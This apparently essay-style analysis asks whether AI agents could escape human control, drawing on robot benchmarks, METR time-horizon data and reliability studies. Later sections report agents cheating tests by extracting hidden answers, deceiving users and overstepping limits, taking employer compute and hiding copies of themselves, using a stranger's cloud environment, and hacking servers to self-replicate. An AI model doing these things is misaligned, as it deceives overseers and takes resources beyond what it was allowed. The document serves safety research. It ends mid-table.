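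Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch in robotics. Both would follow the number of humanoid robots that factories produce. Cotra would also look at improvements in robots' hands, and Lee at cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people will remain essential. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, as a sign that he was wrong.

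Operators could test the need for human maintenance more directly by running a data centre and its power supply for months without staff and recording what fails first. Human cooperation is harder to test. Researchers could have an agent pay volunteers to do a long, tedious job, tell them partway through that the agent no longer has its owner's permission, and count how many continue. If nearly all of them stopped, that would be some evidence that AI's need for workers protects people from a lasting takeover. If most kept working for the money, it would be much harder to rely on that protection.

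## How large the physical gap is and how fast it is closing

AI systems will depend on human workers only while robots remain much worse than people at physical work. In late 2026 robots are still much worse at most of it, but the software that controls them is improving quickly. Some of the fastest progress has come from general-purpose language models rather than models built for robots.

### From camera images to motor commands

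Factory robots have traditionally repeated movements that engineers programmed for a single task. Researchers now want one model that can follow instructions in ordinary language and do many tasks. One of the two main designs is the vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots. Suppose somebody tells a robot arm to put a plate on a stove. The arm works in a loop:

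1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors report the position of the arm and its gripper.
2. The model combines the images, the sensor readings and the instruction, and outputs a movement. This is often seven numbers: three for where the gripper should go, three for how it should turn, and one for how far it should open.
3. Conventional software works out which joint angles will put the gripper there, and the motors move the joints.
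4. The cameras photograph the result, and the loop starts again.

The other main design, the world action model, builds on a video generator and also predicts what the cameras will see next. Some robots use a slow model to plan and a fast one to control movement. In a system called Helix, the fast model runs 200 times a second (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*).

Training data for robot models is much scarcer than text. The internet has a vast amount of writing but hardly any record of the motor commands a robot needs to pick up a plate. Somebody has to create that record, typically by steering a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. Xiaomi trained its model *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours (over eleven years) of real-world recordings. But matching the scale of a language model's training with robot data alone remains costly,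 according to *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026).

Xiaomi's model succeeded 57.4% of the time on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. That was 10.8 percentage points better than the best earlier method, with the largest gain on combinations of tasks that were not in its training data. But the same model succeeded only 13.9% of the time on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks that tests precision and memory, among other things. A single success rate is therefore a poor guide to what robots can do. Such models also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), they usually handle new lighting or backgrounds better than a moved camera or a different starting position.

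### Language models at the controls

Researchers have also connected ordinary language models to robots. The models do best when the job is mostly programming. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude could not do the job alone at the time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

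Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran a second phase of *Project Fetch* with a newer Claude model working alone. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, it took under ten minutes, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six for the team without. It still could not get the dog to bring back the ball. The volunteers' programs had also failed at this, but people with a handheld controller could nudge the ball back because they noticed when the ball went off course and corrected the dog.

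Andon Labs ran a similar comparison in October 2025. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a household robot asked to pass the butter. *LLM robots can't pass butter* reports that people who steered the same robot from a computer, in the same way as the models, generally did much better, so the robot's body cannot explain the difference.

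Choosing every movement of a robot is harder for a language model than writing a program for it. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing every movement of a simulated arm in a kitchen. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none. One of their main problems was judging where things were. With a cursor that reported the distance to any point in the image, the best model's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Models also did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, although that model did even better without supervision. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

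Those results came out in July 2026. In September, Zhang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at the RoboDojo tasks, without any additional training on them. The best of the 40 dedicated robot models on the public leaderboard had managed 19.3%, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9% with the same controls. The comparison with the robot models was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each task and its scoring stages that the robot models did not have. GPT-6 Astra's average also hides a sharp split between tasks:

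| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best dedicated robot model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects as instructed | 30% | 0.7% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks that required some thought and tolerated slightly inaccurate movements. But it did not complete a task based on mahjong in any of its 50 attempts, although it chose the right tile in one recorded attempt.

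Other language models have the same strengths and weaknesses. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in another simulation. The models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions, but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening doors. The leading dedicated robot models scored 63% to 66% on manipulation. All four language models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim.

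*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined where individual movements go wrong across 12 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had to state its aim before each movement, and another copy of the model then judged whether the movement had achieved it. The copy's verdicts matched those of human judges about 80% of the time, and over 90% after the judges reconsidered the disagreements. Only 0.2% of the failures involved an object, category or order other than the one the model had stated. In most of the benchmarks, the most common failure was in grasping. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high, too low or off to one side.

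GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at recovering from these mistakes. Half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement, and it eventually corrected 58% of its failures. It recovered only about a third of the time when it had reached the right place but was slightly misaligned, for instance while fitting a connector into a socket.

### How fast the software is improving

The best evidence on speed comes from *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine language models on real robot arms. The six tasks included capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned partial credit for completing part of a task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%. Models seldom finished a whole task, except for stacking bowls, which the five stronger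 models did in at least 70% of attempts.

Among models released between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. Four months is a short period, though, and the trend cannot last on this test because one more doubling would take the best score to 97%. GPT-6 Astra also graded the test, despite being one of the models tested. Still, the improvement is too large to be an artifact of the grading, and Zhang and colleagues found an even larger jump between two OpenAI models in a simulation that measured success automatically.

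Cost and speed also improved. The best rate rose from 12 completed steps an hour to 54, where a step might be putting one object in the safe. At the higher rate, GPT-6 Astra took just over a minute and cost $4.51 per step. A person could do most of these steps in seconds.

Slowness matters most when a robot has to react. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while language models could issue one every few seconds. The models would have to be 200 to 400 times faster, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command. The same weakness appears on computers. In *Import AI 479*, Clark described a test of games and web tasks that keep running while a model works out its next action. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 36% of them. Models that could pause the tasks passed up to 70% or 80%.

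A robot could avoid much of this problem if it had its own fast model for walking or gripping, and a language model only told it what to do. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks this arrangement could change how quickly robots improve. Engineers currently do a lot of work to adapt a model to each type of robot. If a language model in a data centre could steer any robot with an internet connection, existing machines could become more capable with only a software update that let the model read their sensors and send them commands. Isola notes that hackers might exploit this connection. He also accepts that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than purpose-built systems, and that delays and unreliability remain.

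If Isola is right, the physical gap could narrow suddenly for the robots that people already own, but this would not increase the number of robots or improve their hands.

### Touch, hands and the limits of video

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and robots for thousands of factory jobs, thinks hands are the main obstacle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticised the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. The companies hope that enough data will produce dexterity, as it did speech recognition, image labelling and text generation.

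Brooks argues that those successes depended on existing ways to record speech, pictures and writing that preserved what people needed to understand them. Engineers then built knowledge of these methods into how they prepared data for the models. Robotics lacks an equivalent because nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A video shows how fingers move but not how hard they press or whether something is starting to slip.

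Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. This is good evidence that touch makes fine work much easier. But she still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, which suggests that other senses can partly make up for missing touch.

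Robots can sometimes do this too. In the test by Leet and colleagues, the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper held the thin wall of a bowl or nothing, so the stronger models lifted the gripper and looked to see whether the bowl came with it. Better vision might also prevent many of the failed grasps that Du and colleagues found, since most began with a small error in position. But cameras alone were least adequate for tasks that needed a fit within millimetres, as Brooks would expect.

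Researchers can also start recording touch. In *Import AI 480*, Clark described Tactus, a thin glove from Meta that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object hides it from the cameras. Brooks himself praised a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets a person's hand move a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. So the shortage of touch data may be temporary, but the data will be of limited use to robots whose hands lack touch sensors.

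Ajeya Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, while Timothy B. Lee thinks the bodies are far behind too. On the tasks in these tests, software is clearly a large part of the problem. A newer language model did much better with the same arm, and people did better than language models with the same household robot. But researchers tend to choose tasks that their robots are physically able to do. Where the robot's body was poorly suited to the task, better models helped little. Leet and colleagues placed some bottles so far from the robot that its arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them. The models stood one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never managed two.

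Ordinary work would expose more of these limits. According to Brooks, the most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He calls the idea that humanoids will replace people in manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and he thinks even minimally dexterous ones are more than ten years from being profitable. He has long experience, but he also has a commercial interest in this view because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

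### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best example of AI taking over a difficult physical job. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and by 2026 its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

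This history gives sceptics good reason to expect slow progress, and cars are in some ways an easier case than humanoids. Factories were already mass-producing cars. A driver only has to steer, accelerate and brake, largely succeeding by avoiding contact with other objects, whereas a general-purpose robot has to handle thousands of different ones. Even after more than 270 million driverless miles, an unusual road closure could still confuse the software.

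But self-driving cars did eventually become safer than people on the roads where they drive. Part of the delay came from how dangerous driving mistakes are, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*. A small driving error can kill a child, whereas a robot that drops 1% of its packages is acceptable in a warehouse. Robots might therefore spread much faster through work in which mistakes do little harm.

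An AI system outside human control might also accept accidents that would lose a company its licence, so it would not need to wait until its robots were as safe as Waymo's cars. But it would still have to avoid damaging its own supplies, and a robot that broke a machine in a chip factory could do the system more harm than one that ran into a pedestrian. Maintaining the equipment that AI depends on is therefore closer to driving than to packing boxes, and could take a long time to automate, as driving has.

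### Does Moravec's paradox predict anything?

Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa, leads many people to expect robots to remain clumsy. In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI.

Narayanan thinks the pattern comes from what researchers choose to work on. They ignore countless tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly avoid those that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks look like a paradox because they are either easy for people and hard for machines, like football, or the reverse, like searching the web.

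He also doubts Moravec's claim that reasoning is inherently easy. He thinks it is easy for machines only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and much harder in law or science, where common sense matters and nobody can quickly check millions of answers. AI's recent success in mathematics fits his view and Moravec's equally well. Clark reported, for example, that an AI system had proved a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008, and that a computer program had checked every step.

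According to Narayanan, belief in Moravec's paradox has caused both alarm and false comfort. It leads people to expect superhuman scientists and generals soon, because they think reasoning is easy for machines, and to assume they have plenty of time to prepare for robotics, because they think it is hard. But computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a breakthrough in 2012 and 2013, and robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

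Goldberg defends the paradox, which he says has held for 35 years, and gives a reason for it that does not depend on evolution. Language is a single sequence of words, and English speakers typically use about 20,000 different words. An object in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and a hand with fingers has about 20. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of degrees of freedom.

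The argument from the number of possible movements is weaker than it sounds, because the number of possible sentences also grows exponentially. If each of a hand's 20 joints had ten settings, the hand could be held in 10^20 ways, but five words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can be strung together in about 3 × 10^21 ways. Language models cope with that because they have seen an enormous amount of text, so the shortage of robot data may matter more than the number of possible movements.

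Goldberg's other, stronger point is that a robot has to keep correcting for things it cannot see, however much it plans. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon turns aside, and nobody can predict exactly how, because that depends on tiny points of contact underneath it. People deal with this uncertainty by closing their fingers around an object so that it cannot escape, whichever way it moves.

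The robot tests of 2026 also answer part of Narayanan's criticism, because they measure understanding and movement in the same system on the same kinds of task. Language models nearly always identified what they had to do but often failed to do it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never succeeded at playing tic-tac-toe with a robot arm, although the game itself is easy for a computer. Moravec's paradox therefore describes AI in 2026 fairly well. The paradox is no reason to think that the gap will last, and Moravec himself expected it to close.

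### Measurements that would show the gap closing

The most informative test would compare AI with skilled people operating the same robots by remote control, in homes and workplaces new to both. If AI matched the operators, its software would no longer be the main limit. If the operators also failed, the robots would probably need better bodies or better controls. Human operators can seldom feel what a robot is touching or move its fingers separately, so their results would underestimate what the body could do.

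The tasks should include some that were not chosen to suit current robots. Brooks recommends the roboticist Benjie Holson's list of things any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hand. Replacing a cable or a pump would be more relevant to whether AI could maintain itself. Researchers should time the robots continuously and record how many hours each one works before a person has to rescue or repair it.

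Brooks's claim about touch is easy to test on its own. Researchers could give the same model the same precise tasks with and without fingertip sensors. If the sensors made little difference while scores kept rising, he would probably be wrong about what robots lack. Humanoid shipments are weaker evidence, since a customer may buy a robot for research or publicity. Stronger evidence would be the same customers ordering hundreds more and employing fewer people to do the same work.

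## How long and how reliably agents can work alone

An agent might break into a network in an afternoon, but to stay outside human control, it would have to keep working for months or years while people tried to stop it. The usual measure of how much work agents can do unaided is the time horizon, which METR devised.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR finds it in four steps:

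1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, while METR times them. A task's length is the average time of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. An agent attempts each task, usually eight times, and passes or fails each attempt.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. The curve slopes down, because agents fail more often on longer tasks.
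4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

A five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. The agent may finish in much less time.

The curve is a logistic one, as METR (2026) explained in a note on its assumptions. If one counts task lengths in doublings, the formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half.

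Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so 16 hours must be halved 2.3 times, which gives an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. For a 99% chance, the odds are 99 to 1, so 16 hours must be halved 7.7 times, which gives a horizon of under five minutes. The value of *b* is illustrative but realistic, since the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file imply a *b* of about 0.57 for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model.

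The 99% figure goes beyond what the data can support. An agent that passes a given task 95% of the time will pass all eight attempts about two times in three, so eight attempts can hardly distinguish 95% from 99%. The shape of the curve at that end is also an assumption. It implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but METR found that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. People also fail trivial tasks, at a rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 according to research mentioned in the note.

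### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in early 2025. The figures for later models, with 95% confidence intervals, come from Metavert:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
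| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The growth seems to have sped up. METR estimated in January 2026 that the best horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that agents could not work alone for long enough to escape control, but the figures behind that conclusion are now out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person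 about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Even some specialists did not expect this pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her forecast of 14 January 2026, which put the 50% horizon at about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By early March she thought this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. However, the task set has changed since she made the forecast.

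### When the tasks run out

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is wide, from about five hours to about 60, because the model could already do nearly everything in METR's test. A time horizon depends on where an agent starts to fail, and few of the tasks were hard enough to show that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

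Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis make a large difference to the estimated horizon. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. In another check, METR treated the model as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on short tasks let the fitted curve fall more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The estimated task lengths are also noisy. METR thinks that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

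Cheating also makes it harder to measure how long agents can work alone. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate how well the model does its assigned work, but the skill they show would be useful to an agent trying to get around people's controls.

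The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might also change the doubling time.

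Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may have come from passing through this easier range. That can't explain the later growth, because the best horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026.

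### Why errors build up, and when they don't

Witkin's argument that a takeover would require too many steps depends on how errors compound. If a job takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.7% chance of finishing (0.99^500). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 61%.

But an agent can often notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs a certain share of its mistakes before they do harm. Only the mistakes that remain count against it, so its chance of finishing 500 steps changes as follows:

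| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of finishing |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% |
| 58% | 12% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

GPT-6 Astra eventually corrected 58% of its failed movements when it controlled simulated robot arms. Mistakes are usually easier to fix in software, because a program that fails often produces an error message, and the model can then try something else. Other mistakes give no warning, and some are impossible to undo. An agent that notices it has deleted the only copy of a file still cannot restore it, and an agent in hiding cannot take back an alarm that a security team has already seen.

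METR's curves also suggest that agents do not have a fixed chance of ruining the job at every step. If they did, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks. The curve for Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes, yet predicts success on about 40% of 24-hour tasks. The model therefore does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a fixed chance of failure would predict. Agents repairing their own mistakes could explain the good results on long tasks. Difficulty may also depend on much more than length, with some short tasks containing something the model can't do at all and some long ones consisting of many easy parts. Noise in the task lengths would flatten the curve too, so the comparison cannot show how much repairs contribute.

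In early business trials, agents sometimes failed to recover from their mistakes. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a long time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. These tasks are simple, and the better models usually made a profit. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some then fell into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model running out of room for text, so more memory would probably not have prevented them.

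Those models were from early 2025. The later agents that Andon Labs put in charge of real businesses, including Luna, which ran a shop in San Francisco, lasted much longer without collapsing like this. Their mistakes, such as Luna's lost staff rota, were more like those of a disorganised manager, and the businesses survived partly because people corrected some of these mistakes. Nobody has shown how long such a shop would last if everyone around it stopped helping.

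### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The tasks in METR's original test have clear instructions, results that a computer can check, and requirements that don't change partway through. Some of the best evidence on messier work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which estimated how often the company's agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

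Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, and at 25% of those involving writing the code that runs finished models for users. So an agent may do one part of a large project reliably and often fail at another.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. A model with a horizon of a working week should nearly always finish a three-hour task of the kind METR uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from this gap that the famous charts misrepresent AI's abilities. Naam compared the 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own data with those predicted from the same models' test scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. For September's leading models, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure. That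 implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real work.

The size of these ratios depends partly on Naam's method. He converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons instead of using horizons METR had measured for these models. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 in February was 70 minutes at 80%, about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. OpenAI's agents were newer than Opus 4.6, so the like-for-like ratio is probably higher than six, but it could be far below 133.

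A rough way to check the 12 minutes is to fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two bands, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, going from about 13 minutes to about 16. Two bands are too few for a reliable fit, and both are far longer than the tasks at which agents would succeed 80% of the time. Still, the result agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

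Part of this may not be due to the agents themselves. Some of the tasks that employees give them may be impossible or badly described. If one task in ten were, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in five were, no agent could exceed 80%. Naam discusses this objection himself. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

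OpenAI's agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. An agent working on that scale outside anyone's control would have to earn or steal a lot of computing power to keep going.

### Work that calls for judgement

METR's November update also tested models on tasks with no simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised two of these tests. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models were improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

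Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability, so high test scores do not yet guarantee acceptable office work.

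METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes weaknesses that bear more directly on loss of control. By the spring, agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A lasting escape would require all three, and an agent has no automatic way to check whether its plan for the next six months is good.

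The same report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Success rates can therefore be too high when nobody checks how the agent got its result. An agent that tricks its user into accepting bad work has failed the task, but its ability to deceive the user is relevant to safety research.

### Whether reliability is keeping pace

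Reliability could be improving as fast as ability but lagging behind it, in which case unreliability would be only a temporary limit on agents. If *b* stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often. With *b* at 0.6 and a doubling every 3.6 months, agents would succeed 80% of the time at tasks they now complete 50% of the time after about eight months. Reaching 99% would take a little over two years, if the curve is accurate that far out.

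If *b* is falling, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens, and agents become able to do ever longer tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. METR's figures tentatively suggest this is happening. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%. The rough fit to OpenAI's data suggests the same.

The hint from METR is weak, though. METR tried several kinds of curve, and the one that best predicted results on tasks it had held back used the same *b* for every model. The apparent differences in *b* between models may therefore be mostly noise. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

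The most direct study of reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others. They tested 14 models on four parts of reliability: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, whether its failures can be predicted, and how bad those failures are. They found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports Witkin's forecast that agents will remain unreliable. But the study came out early in 2026, before the models that can do a week's work, and OpenAI's success rates on two- to four-hour tasks have doubled since.

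The 50% horizon is the more relevant figure for a break-in that an agent can attempt repeatedly, and it has grown fastest. A long, secret campaign would need reliability closer to 99% on messy tasks against opponents, and nobody has good measurements for such tasks.

### Tests that would decide it

Researchers could give each new model the same set of tasks and run each task hundreds of times. Proving high reliability takes that many runs, because an agent must succeed about 300 times in a row before one can be 95% confident that it fails a task less than 1% of the time. Most of the tasks could be short, since the aim is to see whether the 80% and 99% horizons are rising, and short tasks cost little to repeat.

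OpenAI and its rivals could do the same with real work by having people and successive models attempt the same sample of employees' tasks. The people's results would show how many of the tasks were possible. The Remote Labor Index, which gives agents complete freelance projects and tests whether a client would accept the results, could play a similar role outside AI companies.

Neither test covers work that lasts for months. To test that, a company like Andon Labs could let an agent run a business without human corrections, introduce occasional faults such as a lost password or a dishonest supplier, and record how long the agent runs between failures it cannot repair. If that interval grew from days to months as models improved, and the 80% horizon on real tasks doubled about as often as the 50% horizon, Witkin would be wrong and unreliability would offer protection only briefly. He would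 look right if, a year from now, agents could complete half of the tasks that take a person a month but still failed one in five of those that take 15 minutes.

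## Whether agents can do what escaping control would take

To get out of human control and stay out, an agent would have to find computers to run on, copy itself to them, break into networks and keep running once people noticed. Working with other agents might help with all of this. During 2026 agents became much better at copying AI models and breaking into networks. There is far less evidence that they could survive a determined effort to remove them.

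### Obtaining computing power

An agent could pay for computing power, take it from the organisation it works for, or steal it from somebody else. Agents have done badly at earning the money to pay for it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days and internet access and told to make as much money as possible, but made nothing in four runs.

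An agent can get computing power more easily by taking it from the company it works for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Many of these agents have the same access as the employee they work for. METR found that they could take roughly as much computing power as that employee could, and run other agents on it without a casual observer noticing. David Rein, a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways agents could do this, found that a small setup running about one copy of a leading model could be hidden there.

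Agents have also used strangers' computers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some of OpenAI's agents got into a test environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, on 9 July. They used it for about four days, until Hugging Face asked Modal to shut them out. Owners can take back stolen computing power at any time, so an agent can use it for long only if it can hide or keep finding more.

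### Copying a model to another machine

Early tests measured the skills involved in self-copying one at a time. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on other computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But this was a pass@10 score, which requires only one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds 7% of the time would have a 52% chance of passing. RepliBench also never required an agent to do all the steps in a row.

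Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, joined the steps together. An agent had to break into a server that contained one deliberate flaw, copy a language model onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own computers, so the researchers had Claude and GPT copy a version of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Claude's results improved greatly within a year:

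| Model | Released | Took control of the server | Moved the weights | Got the copy working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
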